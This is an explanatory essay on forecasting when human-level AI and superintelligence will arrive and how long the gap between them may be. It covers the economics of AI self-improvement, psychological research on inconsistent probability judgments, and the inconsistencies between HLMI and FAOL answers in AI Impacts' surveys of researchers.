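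The overhang argument also assumes that little computing power would be available if AGI arrived today, which is doubtful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If an expert-level AI needed no more than that for a day's work, the same chips could run about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading AI companies employ. An early AGI could therefore lead to a very fast takeoff too.

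*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a later arrival should bring a slower takeoff, for two reasons. First, if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AGI will take a long time to build and then a long time to improve. Second, AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips and producing more chips, and Forethought expects AI to take over the faster kinds of work first. Better software can be used almost immediately, whereas a chip factory takes years to build. If AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, Forethought expects software to drive the takeoff. If that takes until 2045, chip production is more likely to drive it, and takeoff would probably be slower.

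The forces Altman and Forethought describe could operate at the same time, so a forecaster can accept both. But she must then judge which is stronger before she can say whether a late arrival makes a short lag more or less likely.

### Can AI research keep speeding itself up?

Both the date and the lag depend on how much progress a given amount of research produces. Researchers measure this with the returns to research effort, r. If doubling the total research done so far doubles the efficiency of AI software, r is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

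Once AI does all AI research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling also takes more research, because the easy ideas have gone. Assuming that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, the value of r determines which effect wins:

| r | Research needed for the next doubling | AI researchers available | Time the next doubling takes |
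|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 2 times as many | 2 times as long |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 2 times as many | The same |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 2 times as many | 0.7 times as long |

Progress continues but keeps slowing when r is below 1, and it accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. The acceleration can't last forever, because software will eventually run into physical limits.

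Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are wide, running from 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, from 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and from 1.1 to 3.2 for language models.

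To see what these estimates imply, Chan and colleagues used a standard equation from the economics of innovation. If A is the quality of software and AI does all the research, then:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β), where r = λ/β

Here λ is how much extra researchers add to the pace of progress, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 months, the ninth takes about two weeks, and all nine together take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

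A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Economists usually assume the pace would less than double, since researchers often duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. That is still a fast takeoff, so the conclusion depends much more on whether r is above 1 than on λ.

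There are good reasons to doubt that it is. Ho and Whitfill measured research by counting published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. When they used OpenAI's growth since 2022 instead, with a weight of two-thirds on computing power and one-third on staff, their figures give an r of about 0.96. Past estimates may also credit software with progress that came from larger computers. But most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including those would raise r.

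Computing power is a more serious obstacle, because researchers need it to test their ideas. In the same work, Ho and Whitfill show that if the supply of chips stayed fixed and chips accounted for two-thirds of research input, their estimates of r would fall to a third of their size, putting all of them below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that software could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips if AI researchers can easily make up for a shortage of chips. Otherwise, it would accelerate only if ideas became easier to find over time, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. The evidence on whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage is mixed. It points against an explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, but researchers may yet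 find ways to learn more from small ones.

Even a firm limit on the speed of software progress could allow a lot of acceleration. Under one formula in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast, but a year's worth of progress would then take about 12 days. Someone can therefore believe that limited compute will stop an intelligence explosion and still expect superintelligence soon after AGI, if the gap between the two is small enough to cross before progress stalls.

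Training time and data could also slow a takeoff. Training a leading model can take three months or more, but in Chan and colleagues' calculation, the third doubling of software takes less than three months. Developers would have to keep improving existing models or learn to train new ones much faster. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI can generate its own attempts and learn from those that succeed, but in biology it may have to wait for experiments.

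Tasks that only people can do are another possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this by requiring two kinds of progress for an explosion. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough and become more efficient at the tasks it already does. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the likelier obstacle. When he varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, an explosion followed in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as a probability. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

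None of this gives a forecaster much reason to be confident either way. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), from the AI evaluator METR, similarly concludes that several bottlenecks could make an acceleration fizzle out, but that the evidence for each is too weak to rule out a long and rapid one. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues expect growth to level off eventually, as it usually does in nature, but say that nobody knows when. The lag depends on whether AI reaches superintelligence before or after growth levels off.

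The higher r is, meaning the more progress research effort yields, the sooner human researchers and their AI tools should reach AGI, and the faster AI should improve afterward. This is a reason to expect early arrival to go with a fast takeoff, although early arrival may also result from a gradual build-up of useful tools.

### Which beliefs conflict

An arrival date and a takeoff speed rarely contradict each other outright, but they can under Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, which requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. Suppose someone expects a slow takeoff and also expects output to double during 2028. If output grew by 3% a year from 2024 to 2026, it would have to grow by 83% in 2027 to complete the four-year doubling in time, so they can't also expect ordinary growth in 2027. They could still expect AGI to arrive in 2028, since output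 could take four years to double afterwards.

It is also contradictory to believe that software will keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips while believing that r, after allowing for all the bottlenecks, will stay below 1. Most other combinations depend on the reason for the date:

| Why AGI arrives when it does | Lag this suggests | What could explain a different lag |
|---|---|---|
| Early, because self-improvement takes little ability | Short | A shortage of chips, or an agreement to go slowly |
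| Early, because research pays off well | Short | Experiments that need ever more computing power |
| Late, because every improvement is hard | Long | A large stock of unused chips |
| Late, because one insight is missing | Short | Strict regulation, or an AI that is very expensive to run |

The engineer expects superintelligence two or three years after human-level AI, whenever that arrives. This lag is reasonable if human-level AI arrives in 2030 but harder to defend if it arrives in 2045. If it takes that long, the reason may well be that each improvement was harder than she had thought, and later improvements would then probably be hard too. She should therefore expect a longer lag, unless she thinks the delay came from a missing insight or a ban on large training runs. Her chance of superintelligence by the end of 2050 is about 76% with a three-year lag for every arrival date, but it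 falls to 65% if the lag is ten years for arrivals after 2040.

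## Experiments on how people answer linked probability questions

If the engineer's lag depends on when human-level AI arrives, an interviewer has to ask her several linked questions, and each one gives her another chance to contradict herself. Psychologists have studied for decades how people answer such questions, mostly on topics unrelated to AI. They have found that people contradict themselves often and by wide margins, even on simple questions.

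### Single, joint and conditional probabilities

One experiment comes close to questions about arrival and takeoff because it used pairs of dated future events. Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, recruited 557 members of the public online and gave them events such as a merger of NASA with the European Space Agency by 2030 and a human walking on Mars by 2050. There were twelve pairs and four questions about each, and nobody answered more than one question about the same pair. These were the average answers:

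| Question | Merger and Mars | All twelve pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Merger by 2030 | 45% | 46% |
| Merger by 2030 and humans on Mars by 2050 | 47% | 43% |
| Merger by 2030 and no humans on Mars by 2050 | 43% | 42% |
| Humans on Mars by 2050, assuming a merger by 2030 | 50% | 45% |

If the merger happens, humans either reach Mars by 2050 or they don't, so the second and third answers should add up to the first. But they add up to 90%, twice the chance given for the merger. The sum was too high for all twelve pairs.

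The conditional answers don't fit either. Probability theory defines a conditional probability as a ratio:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The conditional probability computed this way from the average answers is 91% across the twelve pairs, but people asked for it directly gave 45%. Averaging different people's answers could explain some of this gap, because it can distort conditional probabilities even when each person's answers are coherent. It can't explain why the answers about the merger didn't add up.

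Zhao and colleagues also asked the same people all the questions, in an experiment with 45 students and a grid of twenty coloured shapes. The grid flashed up four times for a second each, too briefly for anyone to count the shapes. In some sets, for example, 30% of the shapes were red and 10% were red squares, so a third of the red shapes were squares. For sets like these, the students' average answers were 31% for red, 19% for red squares, and 35% for the share of red shapes that were squares. The last answer was nearly right, but dividing each student's answer for red squares by their answer for red gave an average of 70%, because students had overestimated the red squares. A second experiment with 45 other students had similar results.

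People who want to know what an expert believes about takeoff should therefore ask directly rather than calculate it from separate answers about the two milestones. For example, they could ask, "If human-level AI arrives in 2035, how likely is superintelligence by 2038?" But the students had just seen the shapes they were asked about, whereas nobody has seen a takeoff, so a direct answer about takeoff may be no more accurate than a calculated one.

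Zhao and colleagues found a formula that came much closer to the direct answers by replacing the stated chance of the merger with the sum of the two answers that split it into cases. Across the twelve pairs, the formula gave an average of 50%, compared with the 45% that people stated. People's answers about pairs of events were reasonably consistent with their conditional answers, but not with their answers about single events.

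### Why detailed futures seem likelier

In five of the twelve pairs, the average probability of both events was higher than that of the first event alone, though sometimes by only a point or two. Rating two events together as more likely than one of them is called the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1983, and one of their experiments used professional forecasters. Some judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in the following year. Others judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although the first group's question covered a break for any reason, including an invasion of Poland.

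The invasion gave people a cause they might not have thought of themselves, and a detailed AI scenario can do the same. "Superintelligence by 2040" may seem less likely than "AI takes over AI research in 2033, and superintelligence follows by 2040", even though the longer statement can't be true unless the shorter one is.

Tversky and Derek Koehler later offered a general explanation, called support theory. It holds that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. If A and B are the only possibilities, then:

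judged probability of A = s(A) / [ s(A) + s(B) ]

Here s is the strength of the evidence that each description brings to mind. Splitting a description into cases, which psychologists call unpacking, usually brings more evidence to mind. David Mandel found a large effect of this kind when he asked students about terrorism in 2005. On average, their forecasts of attacks by Al Qaeda and of attacks by anyone else added up to 2.4 times their forecasts of terrorism as a whole.

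Intelligence analysts make the same mistake. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave fifty British analysts a fictional case about a detained man who belonged to one of four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. The analysts knew how common each tribe was and had twelve clues, such as the languages the man spoke. In one group, the probabilities analysts gave for the four tribes added up to 154% on average, when they should have added up to 100%. In the other group, which had just learned a standard method for weighing competing hypotheses, the average total was 177%, although the difference between the groups could be due to chance. On the same page of the questionnaire, the analysts also gave the chances that the man was friendly and that he was hostile. These added up to 98% in the first group and 95% in the second.

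Support theory predicts this pattern. Under its formula, the probabilities people give to two opposite outcomes add up to 100%, but the probabilities they give to a longer list of outcomes can add up to more. If an interviewer asked an AI expert separately about a fast takeoff driven by better software, one driven by more chips and one driven by a new insight, her answers would probably add up to more than the chance she would give to a fast takeoff from any cause.

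Unpacking doesn't always raise the total. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which some Italian students estimated the probability that Milan's cathedral was taller than Notre-Dame in Paris, and others estimated the probability of the reverse. Everyone knew that the heights differed, yet the two average answers added up to only 72%. The students may have thought of little evidence for either building. Experts could easily have the same problem when asked what superintelligence would do to the economy, so their answers might add up to too little instead of too much.

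### How the listed options shape the answer

Many surveys avoid these impossible totals by making people divide 100% among a list of options, but the list then influences their answers. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean toward an equal share for every option listed. They suggested that people start with equal shares and then don't adjust them enough for what they know. Psychologists call the result partition dependence.

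A slight change of wording can have this effect even without a list. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) gives the example of two questions about next week's weather. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day?" suggests two possibilities, and so a starting point of 50%. "Will the hottest day be Sunday?" suggests seven, and so 14%. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich tested wordings like these in 2003. Among 94 people who knew little or nothing relevant, 49% gave exactly the equal-share answer (such as one in seven) when the wording suggested the longer list, but only 19% did so when it suggested two possibilities. Having some relevant information didn't remove the effect. In another of their studies, 73 people read part of a recommendation letter and judged the candidate's chance of getting a job, and the median was 40% with one wording and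 23% with the other.

Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans. They found the effect again in most cases, including the job candidate, but it was usually weaker. According to Espinosa (2025), *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, one effect was consistent with the original in size, seven were in the same direction but smaller, and two were indistinguishable from zero. The study that replicated least well asked people to choose between a safe option and a riskier one, so the wording may influence the probabilities people state more than the decisions they make.

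Arrival dates are especially open to this problem because time has no natural divisions. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models an answer as a mixture of the evidence for an event and a prior belief that all the options are equally likely. Suppose the engineer's actual belief counts for 75% of her answer and equal shares count for the rest. She thinks there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2035, and she fills in two forms:

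| Options on the form | Equal share for "by the end of 2035" | Her answer for "by the end of 2035" |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030; 2031–2035; after 2035 or never | 67% | 54% |
| By 2035; 2036–2050; 2051–2100; after 2100 or never | 25% | 44% |

Her median falls before the end of 2035 on one form and after it on the other, though she hasn't changed her mind. The weights are invented, and the listed years may influence someone who has thought hard about AI for years much less. But if a survey lists mostly early years for human-level AI and mostly late years for superintelligence, the lag could look longer than respondents believe it is.

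### Asking for a year or for a probability

A survey can fix the years and ask for probabilities ("How likely is human-level AI by 2040?") or fix the probabilities and ask for years ("By what year is there a 50% chance?"). Someone with consistent beliefs would describe the same distribution either way, but AI researchers' answers tend to imply later dates when the survey fixes the years.

Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) compared the two formats in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, with 1,147 people recruited online. One question asked for the dollar-rouble exchange rate on 31 May 2024. In one format, people spread 100% over five ranges. In the other, they gave the values that they thought the rate had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of being at or below. The correlation between people's accuracy scores in the first and last surveys was 0.58 when the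 percentages were fixed and 0.26 when the ranges were fixed.

Part of this advantage came from the scoring. In the researchers' simulations, when the result fell in an unexpected range, a poor forecaster who had given that range a high probability could get a perfect score by luck. The study therefore gives a good reason to fix the percentages when the aim is to find skilled forecasters, but it doesn't show that experts' dates for AI are more accurate in that format.

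Fixing the percentages also confused some people, who gave values that didn't rise with the percentages. In an AI survey, this would be like giving human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2045 but a 75% chance by 2040, which is impossible because the later date includes the earlier one. An earlier experiment, published in 2008, found that answers were slightly more accurate and less often out of order when the interviewer fixed the values and asked for the percentages. Because the evidence is mixed on which format is better, researchers can't settle a disagreement between two sets of AI dates by discarding the set from the worse format.

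The answer format matters far more for tiny probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, held a tournament on threats to humanity. It also asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when the institute asked for a percentage. When it asked for odds of one in some number and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

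The public survey changed two things at once, so the effect could come from the odds format, the examples or both. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one commenter proposed separating the two by pairing odds with common events, such as a coin landing on tails. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect in experts, who mostly had settled views, and in superforecasters, who were highly accurate in past tournaments and are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller would still be very large.

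Questions about arrival dates usually involve probabilities between 10% and 90%, where an error of this size is impossible. But if experts were asked how likely superintelligence is to arrive within a day of human-level AI, which most would consider very unlikely, the question's format could affect their answers more than anything they know about AI.

### Confusing a conditional with its reverse

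The chance of A given B can be very different from the chance of B given A. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) used a version of a standard example about breast cancer screening. In this version, 1% of women have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it will test positive, so a woman who tests positive has only about an 8% chance of having cancer. Someone who answers 80% has instead given the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive. Research since the 1980s has found that this mistake is common, including among doctors.

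Zhao and colleagues found little sign that their students confused a probability with its reverse. When students judged what share of the red shapes were squares, their answers were generally closer to the correct figure than to the share of squares that were red, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Having seen the shapes probably helped them. The cancer problem also states the reverse probability, which gives a confused person a plausible number to copy.

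In conversation, AI experts can easily confuse the chance of a fast takeoff given early arrival with the chance of early arrival given a fast takeoff, even though they have no grid to look at or number to copy. The engineer gives human-level AI a 20% chance by 2030. Suppose she thinks a takeoff of under three years is 80% likely if AI arrives by 2030 and 40% likely otherwise. Her overall chance of such a takeoff is then 48%, of which 16 percentage points come from early arrival. So if she learned that takeoff would take less than three years, she should give early arrival a 33% chance, not 80%. If she says only that early arrival and fast takeoff "go together", a listener can't tell which of these probabilities she means, or how large it is.

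### Bias or noise?

Contradictory answers don't necessarily come from contradictory beliefs. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people reason according to probability theory but make random errors along the way. In their model, a person judges how likely an event is by recalling cases and counting those in which it happened. Each time, there is a chance d of misreading the case. The average answer is then:

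average answer = (1 − 2d) × actual belief + d

This pulls answers toward 50%, because when an event is rare, there are many more chances to count it by mistake than to miss it. With d at 10%, the engineer's answers would on average be these:

| Human-level AI by the end of | Her belief | Her average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 26% |
| 2035 | 50% | 50% |
| 2040 | 65% | 62% |
| 2050 | 80% | 74% |

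Her median would stay the same, but her other answers would make her seem less confident than she is. If an interviewer instead asked separately about each of the five periods in her original table, her answers would add up to 130% on average.

The model also predicts that answers about two opposite possibilities will add up to 100%, as the analysts' answers about friendly and hostile tribes nearly did. For four possibilities, the expected total is 100% plus twice d. The totals of 154% and 177% would therefore require d to be about 27% for one group of analysts and 39% for the other. If d were 50%, answers would not depend on beliefs at all. Noise could account for the pattern, but only if the analysts made errors at a very high rate. It seems more likely that unpacking the tribes also had an effect of its own.

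Better evidence for the noise model comes from combinations of answers in which its distortions cancel. For any two events, the following sum should be zero:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

In the model, noise adds d to each of the four answers on average, so it cancels out when two answers are added and the other two are subtracted. Costello and Watts found that the result of this calculation averaged close to zero, even though people's individual answers showed the usual biases. This would be hard to explain if people were ignoring the rules of probability.

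A rival account, the Bayesian sampler, also starts from coherent beliefs but explains the pull toward 50% as caution about small samples. Someone who can think of only a few cases, all pointing the same way, has good reason to suspect a fluke and give a less extreme answer. Powell (2023) points out in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments* that the two theories make different predictions about conditional judgments. On either account, people's stated probabilities can break the rules of probability even though their underlying beliefs don't.

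A single contradiction should count less against an expert if it could be random error. An expert who gave superintelligence a 60% chance by 2040, but human-level AI only 50%, might give superintelligence 52% and human-level AI 58% if asked again a week later. If the expert makes the same mistake each time, random error is an unlikely explanation. The expert may have misunderstood the milestones, or a vivid scenario may have made superintelligence seem more likely. Averaging many answers would remove random variation, but not a bias toward 50% or the influence of wording that everyone had read.

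### Whether coherent people forecast better

Mellers and colleagues gave problems like the cancer one to 67 superforecasters, 90 ordinary forecasters from the same tournaments and 186 students. The superforecasters had been in the top 2% in forecasting world events. The table shows the share of each group who came within one percentage point of the right answer:

| Problem | Superforecasters | Ordinary forecasters | Students |
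|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Cracked engine parts | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Balls drawn from urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Cookies drawn from jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| HIV testing | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters did much better, but most still failed three of the five problems. Those who were wrong were generally about as far off as their counterparts in the other groups. More superforecasters seem to have known the rule for such problems, but those who didn't had no better intuition than other people. The comparison can't show why more of them knew it, because the groups differed in other ways. For example, the superforecasters had worked in teams, while the ordinary forecasters had worked alone and received no training in probability.

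Most earlier studies found only a weak link between coherence and accuracy. Mellers and colleagues suggest that this was because the participants in those studies were too similar in skill. Intelligence may explain part of the link, since it is modestly correlated with both. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) introduces a questionnaire that tests how well people understand and apply the rules of probability, and cites recent evidence that more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate. Such a test could help researchers choose whom to survey about AI, although someone who knows the rules of probability well may still know little about AI.

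If coherent people are better forecasters, giving their answers more weight should improve a group's forecast. Mellers and colleagues cite studies in which it did, by around 30%. But when Mandel and colleagues tried this with their analysts, the weighted forecast was slightly less accurate than a simple average. The method would give full weight to an analyst who assigned 25% to each tribe, because those answers are perfectly coherent, even though the analyst had learned nothing from the clues. Similarly, an AI expert with no idea how long takeoff will last could pass any test of coherence by spreading her probabilities evenly.

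Correcting incoherent answers improved the analysts' accuracy much more than weighting did. When Mandel and colleagues replaced each analyst's answers with the nearest set that added up to 100%, the average error fell from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all fifty analysts reduced it to 9. But the same correction reduced the error of random numbers by about the same proportion, from 33 points to 21. So most of the improvement came from removing impossible totals and is little evidence of what the analysts knew.

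Training can also make people more coherent. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015), 43 analysts worked on problems that required updating a probability on new evidence. Before training, the probabilities they gave for two opposite possibilities added up to less than 100%. After brief instruction in laying out the numbers as a branching tree, their answers were more coherent. AI forecasters could draw a similar tree, with a branch for each arrival period and smaller branches for each lag. They could use it to see which conditional probabilities they still had to estimate, but they would have to supply the numbers themselves, while the analysts were given theirs in the problems.

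Almost all the evidence that coherent people forecast better comes from questions that were settled within about two years. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its tournament partly to find out whether people who are accurate about 2024 are also accurate about 2030 and 2050. Establishing that will take decades. Predictions about takeoff are even harder to score. If the engineer predicts a three-year lag conditional on human-level AI arriving in 2035, but it arrives in 2029, nobody will find out whether that prediction was right.

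## What surveys of AI researchers show

We can already check whether AI researchers' forecasts of how fast advanced AI will improve fit their forecasts of when it will arrive, even though nobody can yet score the forecasts of its speed for accuracy. The largest collection of both kinds of forecast comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace and colleagues describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The anonymized answers from that round are public, so outsiders can analyze individual responses as well as the published averages.

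### Who answered which questions

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts emailed everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). About 18,500 of the addresses worked. AI Impacts offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people responded (15%). The earlier rounds drew on two venues and had 352 participants in 2016 and 738 in 2022.

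The people who responded might have had different opinions from those who didn't. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, argues in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that this probably had little effect, because the invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not its risks, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond and expected HLMI earlier, so the forecast date would probably have been slightly earlier if everyone had responded.

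A bigger concern for consistency is that many participants may have answered without much thought. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and only 7.6% of participants reported having thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Most know a great deal about building AI but had no particular reason to work out how its arrival date and takeoff speed are related.

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 gave dates for FAOL. Random assignment means the two groups should hold similar views on average, so a large difference between their answers comes from the questions rather than the people. But nobody gave dates for both, so the survey can't show that any one person gave inconsistent dates.

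The 2023 figures record what researchers thought in October of that year. AI Impacts has since published the 2024 round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. As that title indicates, the expected dates have moved earlier, but the 2023 answers still show how consistent one large group's beliefs about arrival and takeoff were at the time.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

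HLMI covers every task and FAOL covers every occupation. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. In every round, the researchers put it decades later:

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap also appears early in the 2023 forecasts, which reach a 10% chance in 2027 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and in 2037 for full automation of labor (FAOL). By 2047, the chance of HLMI is 50%. The chance of FAOL should then be at least 50% if the forecasts are consistent, but a straight line between the published points puts it at only about 17%. With this many randomly assigned respondents, chance can't explain a 33-percentage-point gap.

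Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 37 years to 24, and the expected wait for full automation of labor (FAOL) fell from about 142 years to 93. Both fell by about a third, which looks like a single change of outlook applied to both questions. But between 2016 and 2022, the wait for HLMI had shortened while the wait for FAOL had grown by about 20 years. Forecasts for narrower milestones also changed much less in 2023. For the 32 tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected date came forward by only one year on average.

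The format of the question also affects the answers. Grace and colleagues gave each format to a random half of the participants. The fixed-years answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while the fixed-probabilities answers put it only 17 years away. The two halves should have given about the same answers, and the published date of 2047 is a compromise between them.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a large discrepancy in answers about when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson. When the survey asked half the respondents for the year with a 50% chance of this, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier. This suggests that about 85% thought it at least 50% likely by 2043, and many thought it much likelier. But when the survey asked the other half how likely this was by 2043, the median answer was only 50%.

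A 17-year difference caused by format is longer than many of the lags that people argue about. Anyone who subtracts a date in one format from a date in the other could therefore find a slow takeoff, or a takeoff that ends before it begins, without learning anything about what researchers believe. The format can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, though, because the gap appears in both formats. These are the answers before any curve-fitting, from Adamczewski's tables:

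| 2023 answers | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for a 10% chance | 5 years | 40 years |
| Median wait for a 50% chance | 20 years | 70 years |
| Median wait for a 90% chance | 50 years | 100 years |
| Average chance within 10 years | 18% | 6% |
| Average chance within 20 years | 35% | 12% |

### Why jobs might seem harder than tasks

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. One possible cause is an instruction that only the HLMI group saw, to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The FAOL group could allow for wars, disasters or bans. If researchers thought that HLMI and FAOL were the same event, and that a disruption would prevent it until after 2047, they would have to think such a disruption about 66% likely by then to lower a 50% chance to 17%. Some may have been that pessimistic, but it seems unlikely that most were, or that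 most read the instruction closely enough for it to matter.

Grace and colleagues suggest in an earlier version of the paper that some people may have thought FAOL required employers to adopt the machines. The question told them to "think feasibility, not adoption", but the mistake is easy to make. Even a review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If this misreading explained the whole gap, the two dates would be consistent. Researchers would expect machines to be able to do everything better and more cheaply for about 70 years before the last human workers were replaced. That is possible, but it implies extraordinarily slow adoption.

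The same version of the paper suggests that people may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not tasks. Someone who expects software to advance much faster than robots would then give two very different dates without contradicting themselves. However, the definition of HLMI says "every task", and the survey's 39 example tasks include folding laundry and wiring a house. Each participant saw only four of these examples, so many may not have had any physical work in mind. People might also think of a task as short and well specified, and of a job as including vaguer responsibilities, such as deciding what needs doing.

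The order of the questions may have mattered as well. Before giving a date for FAOL, people estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become automatable. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. They therefore had to think about the hardest case, which machines must be able to do before FAOL can arrive, just before they answered. The survey didn't ask the HLMI group to name the last task. In aggregate, researchers also expected surgeons and AI researchers to become automatable later than they expected any of the 39 tasks to become feasible, so the two groups had very different examples in mind.

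This last explanation needs no unusual beliefs about disasters, employers or robots. It also fits the experiments in which people's probability estimates change with the cases a question brings to mind. If it is right, many researchers don't have a settled date for either milestone, and the date they give depends on what they are picturing.

Answers to another question give some support to the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked participants how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would get there in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. Even 19 years might be too long, since 60% of participants said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 17% said the first half. But human-level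 performance in separate areas of AI doesn't guarantee a machine that can do everything a surgeon does.

### What the averages conceal

The published dates also depend on the type of curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's three answers. They used a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two answers exactly but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that when the curve couldn't match all three, it often matched two and missed the third. For example, one participant gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

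When he used curves that passed through all three of each person's points, the group's average barely changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable and the errors in the others had little overall effect. Bad fitting therefore doesn't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

The later dates are still much less certain than they look. The half of the group who answered about FAOL in the fixed-years format gave no probabilities beyond 50 years, and their average for 50 years was only 25%, so their date for a 50% chance comes entirely from extending the fitted curves. A gamma curve also always approaches 100%, so it can't represent someone who sees a real chance that FAOL will never happen. It is safer to say that researchers gave FAOL a much lower chance than HLMI over the next 20 years, which their raw answers show directly, than that they expected it in 2116.

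Averaging also hides a sharp split over FAOL. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of people whose curves gave probabilities near zero and another whose curves were near 100%. Opinion on HLMI was spread widely but never split so sharply. Hardly anyone's own estimate was therefore close to the group's 33% or 45% chance of FAOL. Perhaps some people took FAOL to mean the same thing as HLMI, while others took it to mean something far more demanding. That would produce two clusters, and the group's date would depend on how many people fell into each.

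Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and weights them equally. He also takes the median of people's probabilities instead of the average, although he has very little confidence that this is better. His combined curve gives a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Individual forecasts still differ widely, with the middle half ranging from 1% to 60% for 2048.

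His practical reason for combining them is that articles reporting a date from the survey usually give only HLMI. Of the first 20 articles he found that cited the survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. Readers who know only the HLMI date can't tell that it conflicts with the FAOL date. AI Impacts also led with HLMI when it first published the 2022 results, and admitted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that leaving FAOL out of the headline figure was biased.

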